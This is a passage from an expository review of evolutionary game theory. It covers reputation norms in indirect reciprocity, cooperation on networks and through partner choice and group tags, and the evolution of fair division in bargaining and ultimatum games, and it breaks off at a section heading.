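With c = 1, agents must know their partner's reputation more than half the time if b = 2, and more than a fifth of the time if b = 5. This condition protects discriminators only once they are established. For discriminators to be risk-dominant, the probability q of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed 2c/(b + c), which is two thirds when b = 2 and one third when b = 5.

The inequality depends on the assumption that discriminators have good reputations and defectors have bad ones. But a discriminator also refuses to help whenever it recognises a defector, and bystanders have to interpret that refusal.

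### Four ways to judge a refusal

The table shows an agent's new label under four norms.

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose Bob has a bad label for refusing to help a good agent, and Alice, who has a good label, now refuses to help Bob. Under image scoring, Alice becomes bad because only her action counts. The next discriminator to meet her refuses to help her and becomes bad too. Under simple standing, she stays good whether she helps Bob or refuses. Under stern judging, she stays good only if she refuses. Under shunning, she becomes bad either way.

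*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows how to calculate what Alice should do if she cares only about her payoff. She should help if the resulting increase in her chance of a good label, multiplied by the long-run value of that label, exceeds c. When everyone else discriminates under one of these four norms, that value is exactly b.

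With b = 5 and c = 1, and ignoring errors, Alice gains 4 under image scoring by helping Bob, because she gives up 1 and keeps a good label worth 5. Image scoring therefore rewards agents for helping defectors. Unconditional cooperators do better than discriminators, and once they are common, defectors can exploit them. Under simple standing, Alice would lose 1 by helping Bob. Under stern judging, she would lose 6, because she would also lose her good label.

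Under shunning, Alice has no reason to help Bob, so discriminators are stable, but bad labels spread. Suppose everyone discriminates, 1 per cent of intended help fails and bystanders assign the wrong label 1 per cent of the time. According to Glynatsi and colleagues' equation for reputations, 98 per cent of agents are then good under simple standing or stern judging, but only 34 per cent are under shunning. The figure for image scoring would also be 34 per cent if agents kept discriminating even though it was against their own interests.

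*Generous scoring*, a modified form of image scoring, removes the reward for helping defectors. An agent that refuses to help still receives a good label with a fixed probability, which is 0.8 in this example without errors. Helping then raises the chance of a good label by only 0.2, which adds 1 to the agent's expected payoff, the same amount it gives up by helping. Every strategy therefore earns the same against a population of discriminators that uses this norm. Unconditional cooperators have no advantage, but discriminators can still disappear by chance.

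Experiments with people give some support to the more complicated norms. In one experiment described in Santos and colleagues' review, participants tended to help those who had been generous to others. In another, cooperation rose further when participants also had information about their partner's previous partners, but people found such a long chain of information hard to track. Glynatsi and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether people regard refusing a bad agent as justified.

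### The leading eight

In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that can sustain cooperation. They allowed an agent's new label to depend on its action, its partner's label and its own previous label. Each of the eight possible situations can lead to a good or a bad label, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules for judging. An agent's decision to help can depend on both players' labels, which gives 2⁴ = 16 rules for acting and 4,096 combinations of the two.

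Ohtsuki and Iwasa looked for combinations that produce almost full cooperation when errors are rare and that resist any other rule for acting. Eight rules for judging, each with its own rule for acting, met these conditions, and researchers now call them the leading eight. They have the following features in common:

- An agent that helps a good agent becomes or stays good.
- An agent that refuses a good agent becomes or stays bad.
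- A good agent that refuses a bad agent stays good.

These features determine the judgment in five of the eight situations. The other three, in which a good agent helps a bad one or a bad agent helps or refuses to help another bad one, can be judged either way, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. These include simple standing and stern judging but not image scoring or shunning, under which a good agent that refuses to help a bad one becomes bad.

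An agent with a bad label can restore its reputation by helping any good agent. Glynatsi and colleagues call this apology, but unlike the apology payments discussed earlier, it doesn't have to benefit the victim. They also describe refusing to help a bad agent as punishment, although the refuser saves c instead of losing payoff as punishers did in the earlier models.

Glynatsi and colleagues extended the analysis to frequent errors. Suppose 10 per cent of labels are wrong, 10 per cent of intended help fails, and bystanders mistake 10 per cent of refusals for help. Simple standing and stern judging then need b/c to exceed 1/(0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9), or about 1.54, instead of 1. A norm called staying, under which an agent keeps its old label after meeting a bad agent, tolerated the widest range of errors. So stern judging isn't the most stable of the eight, though it often does best in simulations.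 Glynatsi and colleagues suggest it does well there because agents lose more by deviating from it, as in Alice's case.

A stable norm can still be hard to reach from a population of defectors. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026), agents that started as unconditional defectors and learned from experience could reach the cooperative strategy associated with each of the leading eight norms. When reputations are almost always known, these strategies last if the weight agents give to future payoffs exceeds c/b, which is also Nowak's threshold for q. But the researchers supplied the norm in each case, and the agents learned only how to respond to it.

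### How complicated a norm needs to be

The leading eight performed best within a limited set of norms. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018), in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, enlarged the set by letting agents also consider their partner's previous label, which gave 2¹⁶ = 65,536 norms and 256 strategies.

The simulations used a population of 50 agents under each norm, with b = 5, c = 1 and a 1 per cent rate for each of three kinds of error. Agents started with random strategies and imitated one another according to payoff, with occasional mutations. The norm stayed fixed during each simulation.

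Only about 0.2 per cent of the norms, or roughly 130, led to cooperation in more than 90 per cent of interactions. They included stern judging but not simple standing, which had done well in the smaller set. Under the successful norms, an agent became good by helping a partner whose label had stayed good, and a good agent remained good only if it refused to help a partner whose label had stayed bad. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern. Simple standing doesn't, because a good agent can help a consistently bad partner and remain good.

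A norm's complexity can be measured by writing the shortest logical formula for when an agent is good and counting its terms. Image scoring has one term ("helped"), simple standing has two ("helped, or partner was bad"), and stern judging has four ("helped and partner was good, or refused and partner was bad"). The most complex norms have 32. No norm with more than four terms produced more cooperation than stern judging.

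This remained true when agents lost payoff in proportion to the complexity of their own strategy. Discriminators do well under stern judging, and their strategy needs only one term, "partner is good". The payoff deduction did not apply to observers, though, who have the harder task of judging everyone else.

### When agents disagree about who is good

All these results assume that everyone has the same opinion of each agent. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, Ohtsuki and Iwasa's framework amounts to assuming a central authority that watches everyone and assigns the labels. If agents form their own opinions and sometimes make mistakes, they can disagree about an agent even if they all follow the same norm.

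Suppose two observers disagree about whether Bob is good, and both see Alice help him. Under stern judging, the observer who considers Bob good labels Alice good, while the other labels her bad. If she refuses him, the labels are reversed, so the observers disagree about Alice whatever she does. Their disagreement about Alice then affects how they judge the next agent that deals with her. Under simple standing, they would disagree only if she refused, and under shunning only if she helped. Under image scoring, they would always agree, because Bob's label doesn't affect how they judge Alice.

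If each observer independently makes a mistake in 1 per cent of its judgements, two observers who otherwise agree will give an agent different labels about 2 per cent of the time. Under stern judging, each disagreement leads to others, until the two observers label half of the population differently, as they would if they chose labels at random. A lower error rate only delays this. Stern judging, which gives agents the strongest reason to refuse to help defectors, is therefore particularly vulnerable when observers form their opinions privately.

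According to Santos and colleagues' review, a 2018 study by Christian Hilbe and colleagues found that most of the leading eight norms lose stability when reputations are private. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* reports that populations may also split into subgroups that hardly cooperate with one another.

One remedy is for observers to judge an agent by the information it had when it acted. An observer who considers Bob bad would still label Alice good for helping him if she believed he was good. Santos and colleagues call this empathy. In the example above, it would keep disagreement at about 2 per cent, because both observers would judge Alice by the same opinion of Bob. However, they have to know what she really thought of him, because if they relied on her word, she could refuse to help anyone and claim to have thought them bad.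 *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) cites an alternative called pleasing, in which Alice acts on other agents' opinions of Bob instead of her own.

Observers can also restore agreement through gossip or a public announcement, which *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) studies. If the two observers settled on a common label after one judgement in ten, they would disagree about 13 per cent of agents instead of 50. *Quantitative assessment* instead replaces the two labels with a finer scale, so that one mistaken observation need not make a good agent count as bad.

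Some agents may have no reputation. Nowak's discriminators assume strangers are good, whereas *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) adds "unknown" as a third label. The norm must then specify whether to help an unknown agent and how to judge those who do.

Reputations also depend on agents reporting what happened. Everyone benefits when reputations are accurate, but an agent can save effort by leaving the reporting to others. Santos, Pacheco and Santos (2018), in *Social Norms of Cooperation with Costly Reputation Building*, found that only two norms could sustain cooperation when reporting reduced payoffs, and only if agents could anticipate whether their partner would report them.

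### Computing stable norms for artificial agents

Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies interacting programs, usually want norms that a designer can use. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that finds such norms without advance information about which situations need them. A normative system here is a set of rules, one for each kind of situation. It is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone follows it, no agent can gain by following a different rule.

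The researchers tested the program on simulated cars at a junction. It detects situations that lead to collisions and creates possible rules for each, such as giving way to the right. It then gives different rules to different cars and scores each car 0 for colliding, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. Rules with above-average results go to more cars in the next round.

In 1,000 simulations, the program took an average of 54 rounds to settle. Where one of two cars had to stop, all the cars ended up giving way to the right in 49 per cent of cases and to the left in 51 per cent. Either rule lasts because a car that departs from it scores less. If everyone gives way to the right and cars are equally likely to approach from either side, each car averages 0.85. A car that always gave way would average 0.7, one that never did 0.5, and one that gave way to the left 0.35.

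These cars need no reputations, because a car that breaks the rule is immediately worse off. In the donation game, an agent gains immediately by refusing to help, so others have to find out about the refusal and respond to it. The program also creates the rules and decides how many cars receive each one, which agents do for themselves in the reputation models.

### Regularities, conventions and judgements

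According to Morales and colleagues, earlier evolutionary work treats a norm as a behavioural regularity that emerges when most agents adopt the same strategy and prefer to follow it as long as the others do. In their own work, a norm is a rule that the program gives to the cars, such as a ban on moving forward when another car is coming from the right. The leading eight are rules too, but they are rules for judging what others have done, so it helps to separate three things:

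- A *behavioural regularity* is anything that most agents do, for whatever reason. Universal defection is one.
- A *convention* is a regularity that agents follow because others do, when another would have worked too. Giving way to the right is a convention.
- A *norm backed by judgement* is a rule by which agents assess one another's actions and treat one another accordingly. Stern judging is an example.

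Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, show how a regularity can turn into a convention. In their example, one group prefers to wear swimsuits at the beach and another prefers to be naked. If people care more about their own preference than about matching others, each group does what it likes. If matching matters more, one group usually adopts the other's behavior, though separate customs can survive when the groups are about equally powerful.

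Helbing and Johansson also consider people who don't mind being different but suffer from others' disapproval. The equations are the same, so the spread of a behaviour alone can't show whether people are judging one another.

The models differ in how much the researchers fix beforehand.

| Model | Fixed by the researchers | What emerges |
|---|---|---|
| Helbing and Johansson | Each group's preferences and the value of matching | Separate customs or a shared convention |
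| Morales and colleagues | The scores and the method of generating rules | A convention for each situation |
| Santos and colleagues (norm complexity) | One norm for judging everyone | Strategies for acting under that norm |

In most reputation models, the modeller chooses in advance the norm by which agents are judged. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (2025) points out that the standard models impose the same norm on every agent, although experiments show that people's norms vary. Recent work on learning takes a similar approach. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), for example, uses two of the "leading eight" strategies, one strict and one lenient, as predefined opponents.

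*Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) went further by letting norms compete. According to a review by Santos and colleagues, agents in the model imitate successful strategies within their tribe, and tribes with higher payoffs impose their norm on others. Stern judging emerged as a successful norm, even though more complicated ones were available. The model shows how one norm could replace another, but it assumes that members of each tribe already judge each other by a common norm, so it doesn't explain how they began to judge or how they came to agree.

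The labels "good" and "bad" have no moral content of their own. Glynatsi and colleagues note that they are interchangeable, because agents would help and refuse exactly as before if we swapped the labels throughout a norm and its strategies. "Good" comes to mean "deserving help" only because the strategies that spread are the ones that help agents with that label.

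## How affiliation evolves through partner choice, networks and group markers

In the reputation models, agents meet at random and decide only whether to help. People also show affiliation, which here means a tendency to seek, keep or favour particular partners or members of their own group. The term refers only to behaviour, because the agents have no feeling of belonging.

Some researchers place agents on a fixed network, some let them drop partners and find new ones, and others give them visible group markers. Agents on a fixed network don't choose their neighbours, so those models show how affiliation affects cooperation but not how affiliation arises.

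### Meeting one's own kind

All these models depend on assortment, the degree to which agents with the same strategy meet each other more often than chance would have it. Suppose an agent meets its own type for certain with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoffs in the donation game are

cooperator: b[r + (1 − r)x] − c

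defector: b(1 − r)x

The cooperator's advantage is rb − c, so cooperation pays when

rb > c

Suppose b = 5, c = 1 and 20 per cent of the population cooperates. If r = 0.3, cooperators meet other cooperators in 44 per cent of their encounters and defectors meet them in 14 per cent, so cooperators earn an average of 1.2 and defectors 0.7. If r = 0.1, those rates are 28 and 18 per cent, and defectors earn more, with 0.9 against 0.4. Cooperators earn more than defectors whenever r is above 0.2, whatever their share of the population.

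Biologists know this condition as Hamilton's rule, in which r is the genetic relatedness of helper and recipient. But cooperators can benefit from assortment without being relatives, as long as something brings them together. Economists also use r to work out which moral preferences would evolve.

### Fixed networks

If agents copy their neighbours, cooperators tend to end up next to other cooperators. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out when this is enough to make cooperation spread. Their agents play the donation game with k neighbours each. At each step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with better chances for those with higher payoffs. Selection then favours cooperators if

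b/c > k

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty place. Ohtsuki and colleagues calculate that the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has. It therefore receives b more, but gives up c for each of its k neighbours. With four neighbours and c = 1, b has to exceed 4 for the cooperator to have the higher payoff.

They derived the rule for weak selection in a population much larger than k, where every agent has the same number of neighbours. In simulations it also held approximately when agents had different numbers of neighbours, with k as the average. The result depends more on how agents replace one another. If an agent can keep its own strategy or imitate a neighbour, b/c must exceed k + 2. If a successful agent reproduces first and its offspring replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation.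 In that case, a cooperator at the edge of a cluster competes directly with the defector next to it. The defector receives the cooperator's help, which cancels out the cooperator's advantage from having one more cooperating neighbour.

Cooperators must therefore meet other cooperators more often than their competitors do, not just more often than chance. The imitation rule that Pereira's group uses on networks also compares two adjacent agents, so the same argument counts against cooperation under that rule when selection is weak.

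Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, found the exact threshold for any network under weak selection and the first of these replacement rules. A star, in which every agent is tied only to a central hub, can't support cooperation at any b/c, but two stars with linked hubs can if b/c exceeds 2.5. Of 1.3 million computer-generated networks, 71 per cent could support cooperation if the benefit was large enough.

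Strong ties between pairs helped cooperation most. By Allen and colleagues' formula, cooperation needs b/c above 10 when agents in a large population have ten equal ties. If one tie is nine times as strong as each of the others, so that half of an agent's interactions are with one partner, the threshold falls to 3.6. They found a similar effect in data on zebras and wild asses. A network of every observed association behaved like a well-mixed population, but a network that gave most weight to preferred companions could support cooperation.

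### Highly connected agents

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) found that cooperation did better in every dilemma they studied when agents differed more in how many neighbours they had. The effect was strongest on scale-free networks, which have a few highly connected hubs.

Suppose b = 2 and c = 1, and a cooperating hub has 50 neighbours, of whom 30 cooperate. The hub earns 60 − 50 = 10, more than the 8 that a defector earns from four cooperating neighbours. The hub's neighbours therefore tend to copy it, which raises its payoff further. A defecting hub would earn 60 at first, but its payoff would fall as its neighbours copied it and stopped helping it.

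This advantage comes from adding up payoffs over all neighbours. The cooperating hub averages 0.2 per neighbour, while the defector averages 2. Fu and Hauert report that averaging payoffs can remove the benefit of unequal networks. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* reports that the advantage becomes much greater if a cooperator divides one fixed contribution among all its neighbours. The hub in the example would then give up 1 instead of 50. Results about hubs therefore depend on whether helping more neighbours takes proportionally more effort.

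Unequal networks don't guarantee cooperation, even where they help. In *From Local to Global Dilemmas in Social Networks*, Pinheiro, Pacheco and Santos (2012) found that when neighbours play a prisoner's dilemma on an even network, cooperators and defectors coexist. On an unequal network, the population as a whole behaves more like a stag hunt, in which the outcome depends on how many cooperators it starts with.

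### Choosing and dropping partners

In many real networks, members have far too many ties for b/c > k to be realistic. Film actors, for example, average about 30 ties to other actors. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) therefore lets agents change their ties as well as their strategies.

Both cooperators and defectors do better with cooperating neighbours, so a tie between two cooperators stays in place. In a tie between a cooperator and a defector, the cooperator tries to leave and the defector tries to keep the tie. The imitation formula gives the cooperator's chance of success, based on its total payoff minus the defector's. A cooperator that succeeds forms a new tie with a random neighbour of the defector. These neighbours are sensible candidates because the defector has also been seeking cooperators. If two defectors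 share a tie, both try to leave, and the same formula determines which of them keeps the tie and moves it to a new partner.

The simulations began with 1,000 agents, half of them cooperators, with 30 ties each, b/c = 2 and β = 0.005. Cooperators disappeared when ties were fixed, but eliminated defectors when there were more than about four tie updates per strategy update. At that ratio, an agent reconsiders about eight of its 30 ties each time it revises its strategy, because each tie involves two agents. Ohtsuki and colleagues' rule would require b/c to exceed 30 on a fixed network with as many ties, although the rule applies to the chances of a lone cooperator, not to a population that is already half cooperators.

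The required speed rises with β and with the number of ties, since more ties must be replaced. Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators. With b = 2 and c = 1, the cooperator earns 0 and the defector 30. At β = 0.005 the cooperator leaves 46 per cent of the time, but at β = 0.05 it would leave only 18 per cent of the time. The model thus gives successful defectors some power to keep cooperators from leaving. If agents could always leave, the required speed would probably be lower.

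*The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* (Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues, 2008) examines how willing agents become to drop bad partners when this willingness can evolve too. Competition between cooperators and defectors led to an arms race in how quickly they adjusted their ties. Partner choice can also encourage fair offers, since an agent that offers too little may lose its partner.

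### Group markers

Agents that can't observe a partner's behaviour might use a visible marker, or tag, to guess whether it will cooperate. In *Evolution of Cooperation Without Reciprocity* (2001), Rick Riolo, Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod gave each of 100 agents a tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance. An agent helped a partner if their tags differed by no more than its tolerance. Helping reduced the agent's payoff by 0.1 and raised its partner's by 1. Successful agents passed on their tags and tolerances, with occasional mutations. With three random partners per generation, agents helped in about 74 per cent of encounters, though they had no memory or reputations.

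Gilbert Roberts and Thomas Sherratt objected in *Does Similarity Breed Cooperation?* (2002) that these agents could not refuse to help others with identical tags, because tolerance couldn't fall below zero. Copying also produced many agents with identical tags. When Roberts and Sherratt allowed agents to refuse partners with the same tag, cooperation collapsed.

Their objection applies to tags in general. A defector that has the same tag as a group of helpers receives the benefit b from them and gives nothing back, so it spreads within the group until the tag no longer predicts help. Tags can create assortment only if something keeps the tag and the helpful strategy together.

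*The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (Hammond and Axelrod, 2006) modelled cooperation among agents that reproduced locally on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent had one of four colours, with one rule for neighbours of its own colour and another for neighbours of other colours. This gave four possible strategies: help everyone, help nobody, help only one's own colour, or help only other colours. An agent started each period with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing. Each act of helping lowered the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raised the recipient's by 3. Offspring appeared in an empty place next to the parent and usually inherited its colour and strategy.

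In the last 100 of 2,000 periods, 76 per cent of agents helped only agents of their own colour. The figure would have been 25 per cent if the strategies had been equally common. Agents helped in about 74 per cent of interactions.

On a full grid with a straight border between two colours, each agent at the border has three neighbours of its own colour and one of the other, which helps explain why favouritism spreads.

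| Strategies on the two sides | Change in reproduction chance at the border |
|---|---|
| Both help everyone | +8 points for each |
| One helps everyone, the other only its own colour | +5 and +9 points |
| Both help only their own colour | +6 points for each |

At the border, then, favouritism is a prisoner's dilemma between groups, with refusing outsiders as the defection.

The colours protect helpers from outsiders, but not from free-riders of their own colour. Local reproduction protects them from these free-riders by grouping helpers with helpers and defectors with defectors, much as clustering on the grid protected guilt-prone agents. Hammond and Axelrod's model therefore overcomes the objection to the earlier tag model, but does so by adding a second source of assortment.

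### From favouritism to hostility

Agents in Hammond and Axelrod's model could refuse to help outsiders but could not harm them. The mathematics of assortment shows how harmful behavior could also spread.

Suppose a population has equal numbers of red and blue agents, and 75 per cent of the reds but only 25 per cent of the blues help partners of their own colour. If everyone meets random partners of their own colour, helpers receive help in 62.5 per cent of encounters and non-helpers in 37.5 per cent, because most helpers are red and most reds are helpers. Helpers do better on average if 0.25b > c, where b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it, so the benefit must be more than four times the cost.

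Suppose instead that the strategy is to harm partners of the other colour, reducing their payoff by h at a cost c. Carriers suffer harm in 37.5 per cent of their encounters with the other colour and non-carriers in 62.5 per cent, so carriers do better if 0.25h > c. The same link between colour and strategy that makes it worthwhile to help insiders makes it equally worthwhile to harm outsiders. In both cases the advantage lasts only while the strategy is more common in one colour than in the other, so it would disappear once everyone had the strategy.

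Harm can spread even without markers. Allen and colleagues found that many of the networks that don't support cooperation favour spite, which means giving up payoff to reduce another agent's. In a group of three agents who all interact, selection favours spite when the harm is more than twice the cost. An agent can't meet itself, so in such a small group it meets its own type less often than its competitors meet that type. Here r is −1/2, so a harmful action, for which b is negative, can satisfy rb > c.

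Partner choice can divide a population too. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* describes networks with both friendly and hostile ties, where agents befriend their friends' friends and become enemies of their friends' enemies. This process can efficiently produce cooperation within groups. Members of a group can therefore cooperate at high rates while being hostile to everyone outside it, and a measure that counts only help between members won't detect that hostility.

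### Agreements and loyalty

Pereira's group covers only part of affiliation. In their agreement models, proposers choose partners for a single interaction or one repeated game by refusing to play with those who reject an agreement. Han describes proposing an agreement as a way to clarify a partner's intentions while showing one's own. Chance still determines who meets whom in these models, and agents don't seek out a partner who kept an earlier agreement.

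In their 2021 review, Pereira and colleagues distinguish this kind of commitment from loyalty, in which individuals choose partners they have interacted with before. They say their work doesn't consider loyalty.

Suppose Alice has just completed a ten-round agreement with Bob, and Carol offers her the same terms with a slightly lower arrangement cost. If Alice is merely committed, she keeps her agreement with Bob until it ends and then moves to Carol. If she is loyal, she might stay with Bob because of their shared history. The agents who adjust their ties in Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts's model aren't loyal in this sense. They keep a neighbour only because it currently cooperates, and they try to leave as soon as it becomes a defector, however long it has cooperated.

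Loyalty could help cooperation by creating the strong pairwise ties that lowered the threshold from 10 to 3.6 in the earlier example. *Strong links promote the emergence of cooperative elites* notes that strong ties and high cooperation often occur together, for instance in medieval commerce, the diamond trade and criminal organisations, though this alone doesn't show that the ties cause the cooperation. However, a loyal agent would be slow to leave a partner that had begun to defect, and Van Segbroeck and colleagues' arms race suggests that this slowness can be a serious disadvantage. Whether loyalty would spread probably depends on how often old partners start defecting and how hard it is to find a good new one.

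## How fair division evolves

In the donation game, an agent only decides whether to help. Agents that produce or find something together also have to divide it. In the 1990s, the philosopher Brian Skyrms studied this problem with a game devised by the mathematician John Nash. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

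Self-interest doesn't favour any particular division. A player whose partner will demand 90 per cent does best by demanding 10, so a 90–10 split is as much an equilibrium as an equal one. Yet Alexander and Skyrms (1999) report in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people who play this game in experiments split equally, and they ask whether cultural evolution can explain why.

### Why equal division is not the only outcome

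If everyone demands half, a newcomer that demands more gets nothing, and one that demands less gets less. Demanding half is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in this game. If everyone demanded a third, for example, a newcomer could demand two thirds and get it every time.

But a mixture of unequal demands can also be stable. Suppose half the population demands one third of the cake and the other half demands two thirds. Modest players always get their third. Greedy players get two thirds when paired with a modest player and nothing when paired with each other, so they also average one third. A newcomer that demands half succeeds only with modest partners and averages one quarter. If greedy players become more common, they clash more often and earn less than modest ones, so the population returns to the even mixture. On average, a third of the cake is wasted, and everyone would do better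 on average if all demanded half.

Alexander and Skyrms ran the replicator dynamics 100,000 times from random starting mixtures, with a sum of ten dimes in place of the cake.

| Final state | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27.5% |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8.8% |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1.5% |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 0.04% |

With larger or smaller units, equal division still took over in 57 to 63 per cent of runs, so it is the most likely outcome but far from certain.

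Occasional experiments by individual agents would eventually move a population from an unequal mixture to equal division, but this could take an extremely long time. In the mixture of agents demanding 4 and agents demanding 6, everyone averages 4. An agent that demands 5 averages more than 4 only if more than 80 per cent of its partners demand 5 or less. To reach that level in a population of 10,000, 1,334 of the agents demanding 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time.

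### Like-minded partners and neighbours

Skyrms found that assortment (the r of the previous section) makes equal division much more likely. With some assortment, greedy players meet each other more often, so the unequal mixture contains fewer of them, and an agent that demands half sometimes meets another that does the same. Its average share rises from 1/4 to 1/4 + r/2, while the others still average 1/3, so it can invade if r is above 1/6. In Skyrms's simulations with these three demands, the unequal outcome had practically disappeared at r = 0.2.

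D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that only players who demand half have a reason to seek each other out. Greedy players do better by avoiding each other, and modest players get their third from anyone. When only the players demanding half sought each other out, again with r = 0.2, the unequal outcome returned, because a newcomer demanding half would average 0.3, which is less than 1/3. When greedy players also avoided each other to the same degree, the range of starting points that led to the unequal outcome grew by about two thirds. A small amount of assortment therefore guarantees equal division only if it also applies to greedy players, who do better without it.

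Equal division can be more likely to evolve when agents interact with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid, where each played with its eight nearest neighbours and copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5 per cent of runs, after an average of about 16 generations. When agents had eight random partners in each generation instead, it took over in only about 68 per cent of runs, so the copying rule alone doesn't explain the result.

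Where agents that demand 5 border a mixture of agents that demand 4 and 6, those demanding 5 one row behind the border meet only each other and earn 8 × 5 = 40. An agent demanding 6 at the border gets nothing from its three neighbours that demand 5, so it earns at most 5 × 6 = 30. Equal division can therefore hold its border and advance into the mixture.

### Offers that a partner can refuse

In the ultimatum game, a responder interested only in its own payoff gains by accepting any offer above zero, since rejection leaves both players with nothing. A self-interested proposer should therefore offer as little as possible. However, Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000) report in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* that most proposers in experiments offer 40 to 50 per cent, and that about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent.

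Their simplest model has two possible offers, for example 0.4 and 0.1 of the sum, and each agent plays both roles. Three strategies matter:

- *Low* agents offer 0.1 and accept either offer.
- *Fair* agents offer 0.4 and reject 0.1.
- *Easygoing* agents offer 0.4 but would accept 0.1.

The table shows the row player's total from one game in each role.

| | Low | Easygoing | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
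| Low | 1 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Easygoing | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

A low agent does badly in a fair population because everyone rejects its offers. But easygoing agents earn as much as fair ones when nobody makes low offers, so they can spread by chance. Once fair agents make up less than a third of the population, low agents can invade and eventually take over.

Nowak and colleagues then let proposers sometimes learn which offers a responder had accepted before. If this information lowers the average offer to easygoing agents by even 0.01, fair agents earn 0.01 more than easygoing ones in any mixture of the two, and easygoing agents spread less readily by chance. A responder who rejects a low offer loses a little payoff now but prevents low offers later, even from different proposers.

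In another simulation from the same study, 100 agents could make any offer and set any minimum demand. Without information about past games, offers and demands both fell close to zero. As more agents learned of each accepted offer, both rose to nearly half, with demands slightly below offers.

This result depends on the restriction that no agent demands more as a responder than it keeps as a proposer. Nowak and colleagues note that without this restriction, perfect information would lead proposers to offer almost everything, because the responder would in effect set the terms. Reputation therefore explains why responders can hold out for more than a tiny share, while the restriction helps explain why they demand no more than half.

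### Fair offers without reputations

Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013) found in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* that fair offers can evolve without information about past games if chance plays a large enough part. In their simulations of 100 agents, agents were more likely to copy others with higher payoffs, and sometimes adopted a random offer and minimum demand.

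When such mutations are rare, at most two strategies compete at a time, and an agent can succeed by reducing its rival's payoff more than its own. Suppose one agent offers and demands 0.4, and another offers and demands 0.3. The second accepts the first's offer, so the first keeps 0.6 and the second gets 0.4. The first rejects the second's offer, so neither gains anything from it. Up to one half, an agent that offers and demands more beats more rivals, but by a smaller margin, and the best compromise is to offer and demand 1/3.

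When mutations are frequent, an agent meets partners of every kind, and it does best to accept any amount and offer half. If responders' minimum demands are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a random responder accepts an offer of p with probability p. The proposer then earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1/2.

Between these extremes, both effects matter. For weak selection, Rand and colleagues derived the most common strategy when Nu is greater than 1, where N is the population size and u the mutation rate:

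offer = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu)

minimum demand = 1 / (2 + Nu)

With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 0.02, the most common strategy offers 37.5 per cent and demands at least 25 per cent. In simulations with stronger selection, some combinations of selection strength and mutation rate produced average offers of 30 to 50 per cent and average demands of 20 to 35 per cent. Rand and colleagues report the same ranges for experiments with people. Under very strong selection, offers and demands were minimal again.

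Rand and colleagues argue that chance alone doesn't explain these averages, even though both would be 50 per cent without any selection. They point out that the single most common strategy was also fair, which random drift wouldn't produce. This is a good argument, although when selection is very weak the most common strategy is only slightly more common than the rest. The match with experiments is less impressive, because they could vary both selection strength and the mutation rate to find it.

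They also tested two predictions on 140 people, who played an ultimatum game online for 40 cents. Participants who found it harder to tell who was successful in their daily lives made higher offers and demands, as the model predicts for weaker selection. Those who considered first impressions unreliable made higher offers but not higher demands, as the model predicts for more frequent mutation. These are correlations based on one survey question each, so they provide only limited support.

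In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) found that weaker selection favoured fairness when proposers and responders belonged to separate species. Under stronger selection, agents evolved fairer strategies if they interacted locally.

### Groups of responders

Fernando Santos, Francisco Santos and colleagues extended the ultimatum game to groups. One proposer makes an offer to several responders, who share it equally if enough of them accept. The researchers found that offers rose when more responders had to agree.

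In the calculation for frequent mutations, five responders have minimum demands spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proposer's best offer depends on how many of them must accept.

| Acceptances required | Best total offer | Proposer keeps | Each responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 30% | 70% | 6% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 40% | 12% |
| 5 of 5 | 83% | 17% | 17% |

The proposer only has to satisfy the least demanding responder if one acceptance is enough, but must satisfy the most demanding one if all responders have to accept. In the second case, with these demands, its best offer gives all six players an equal share.

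### Paying agents to be fair

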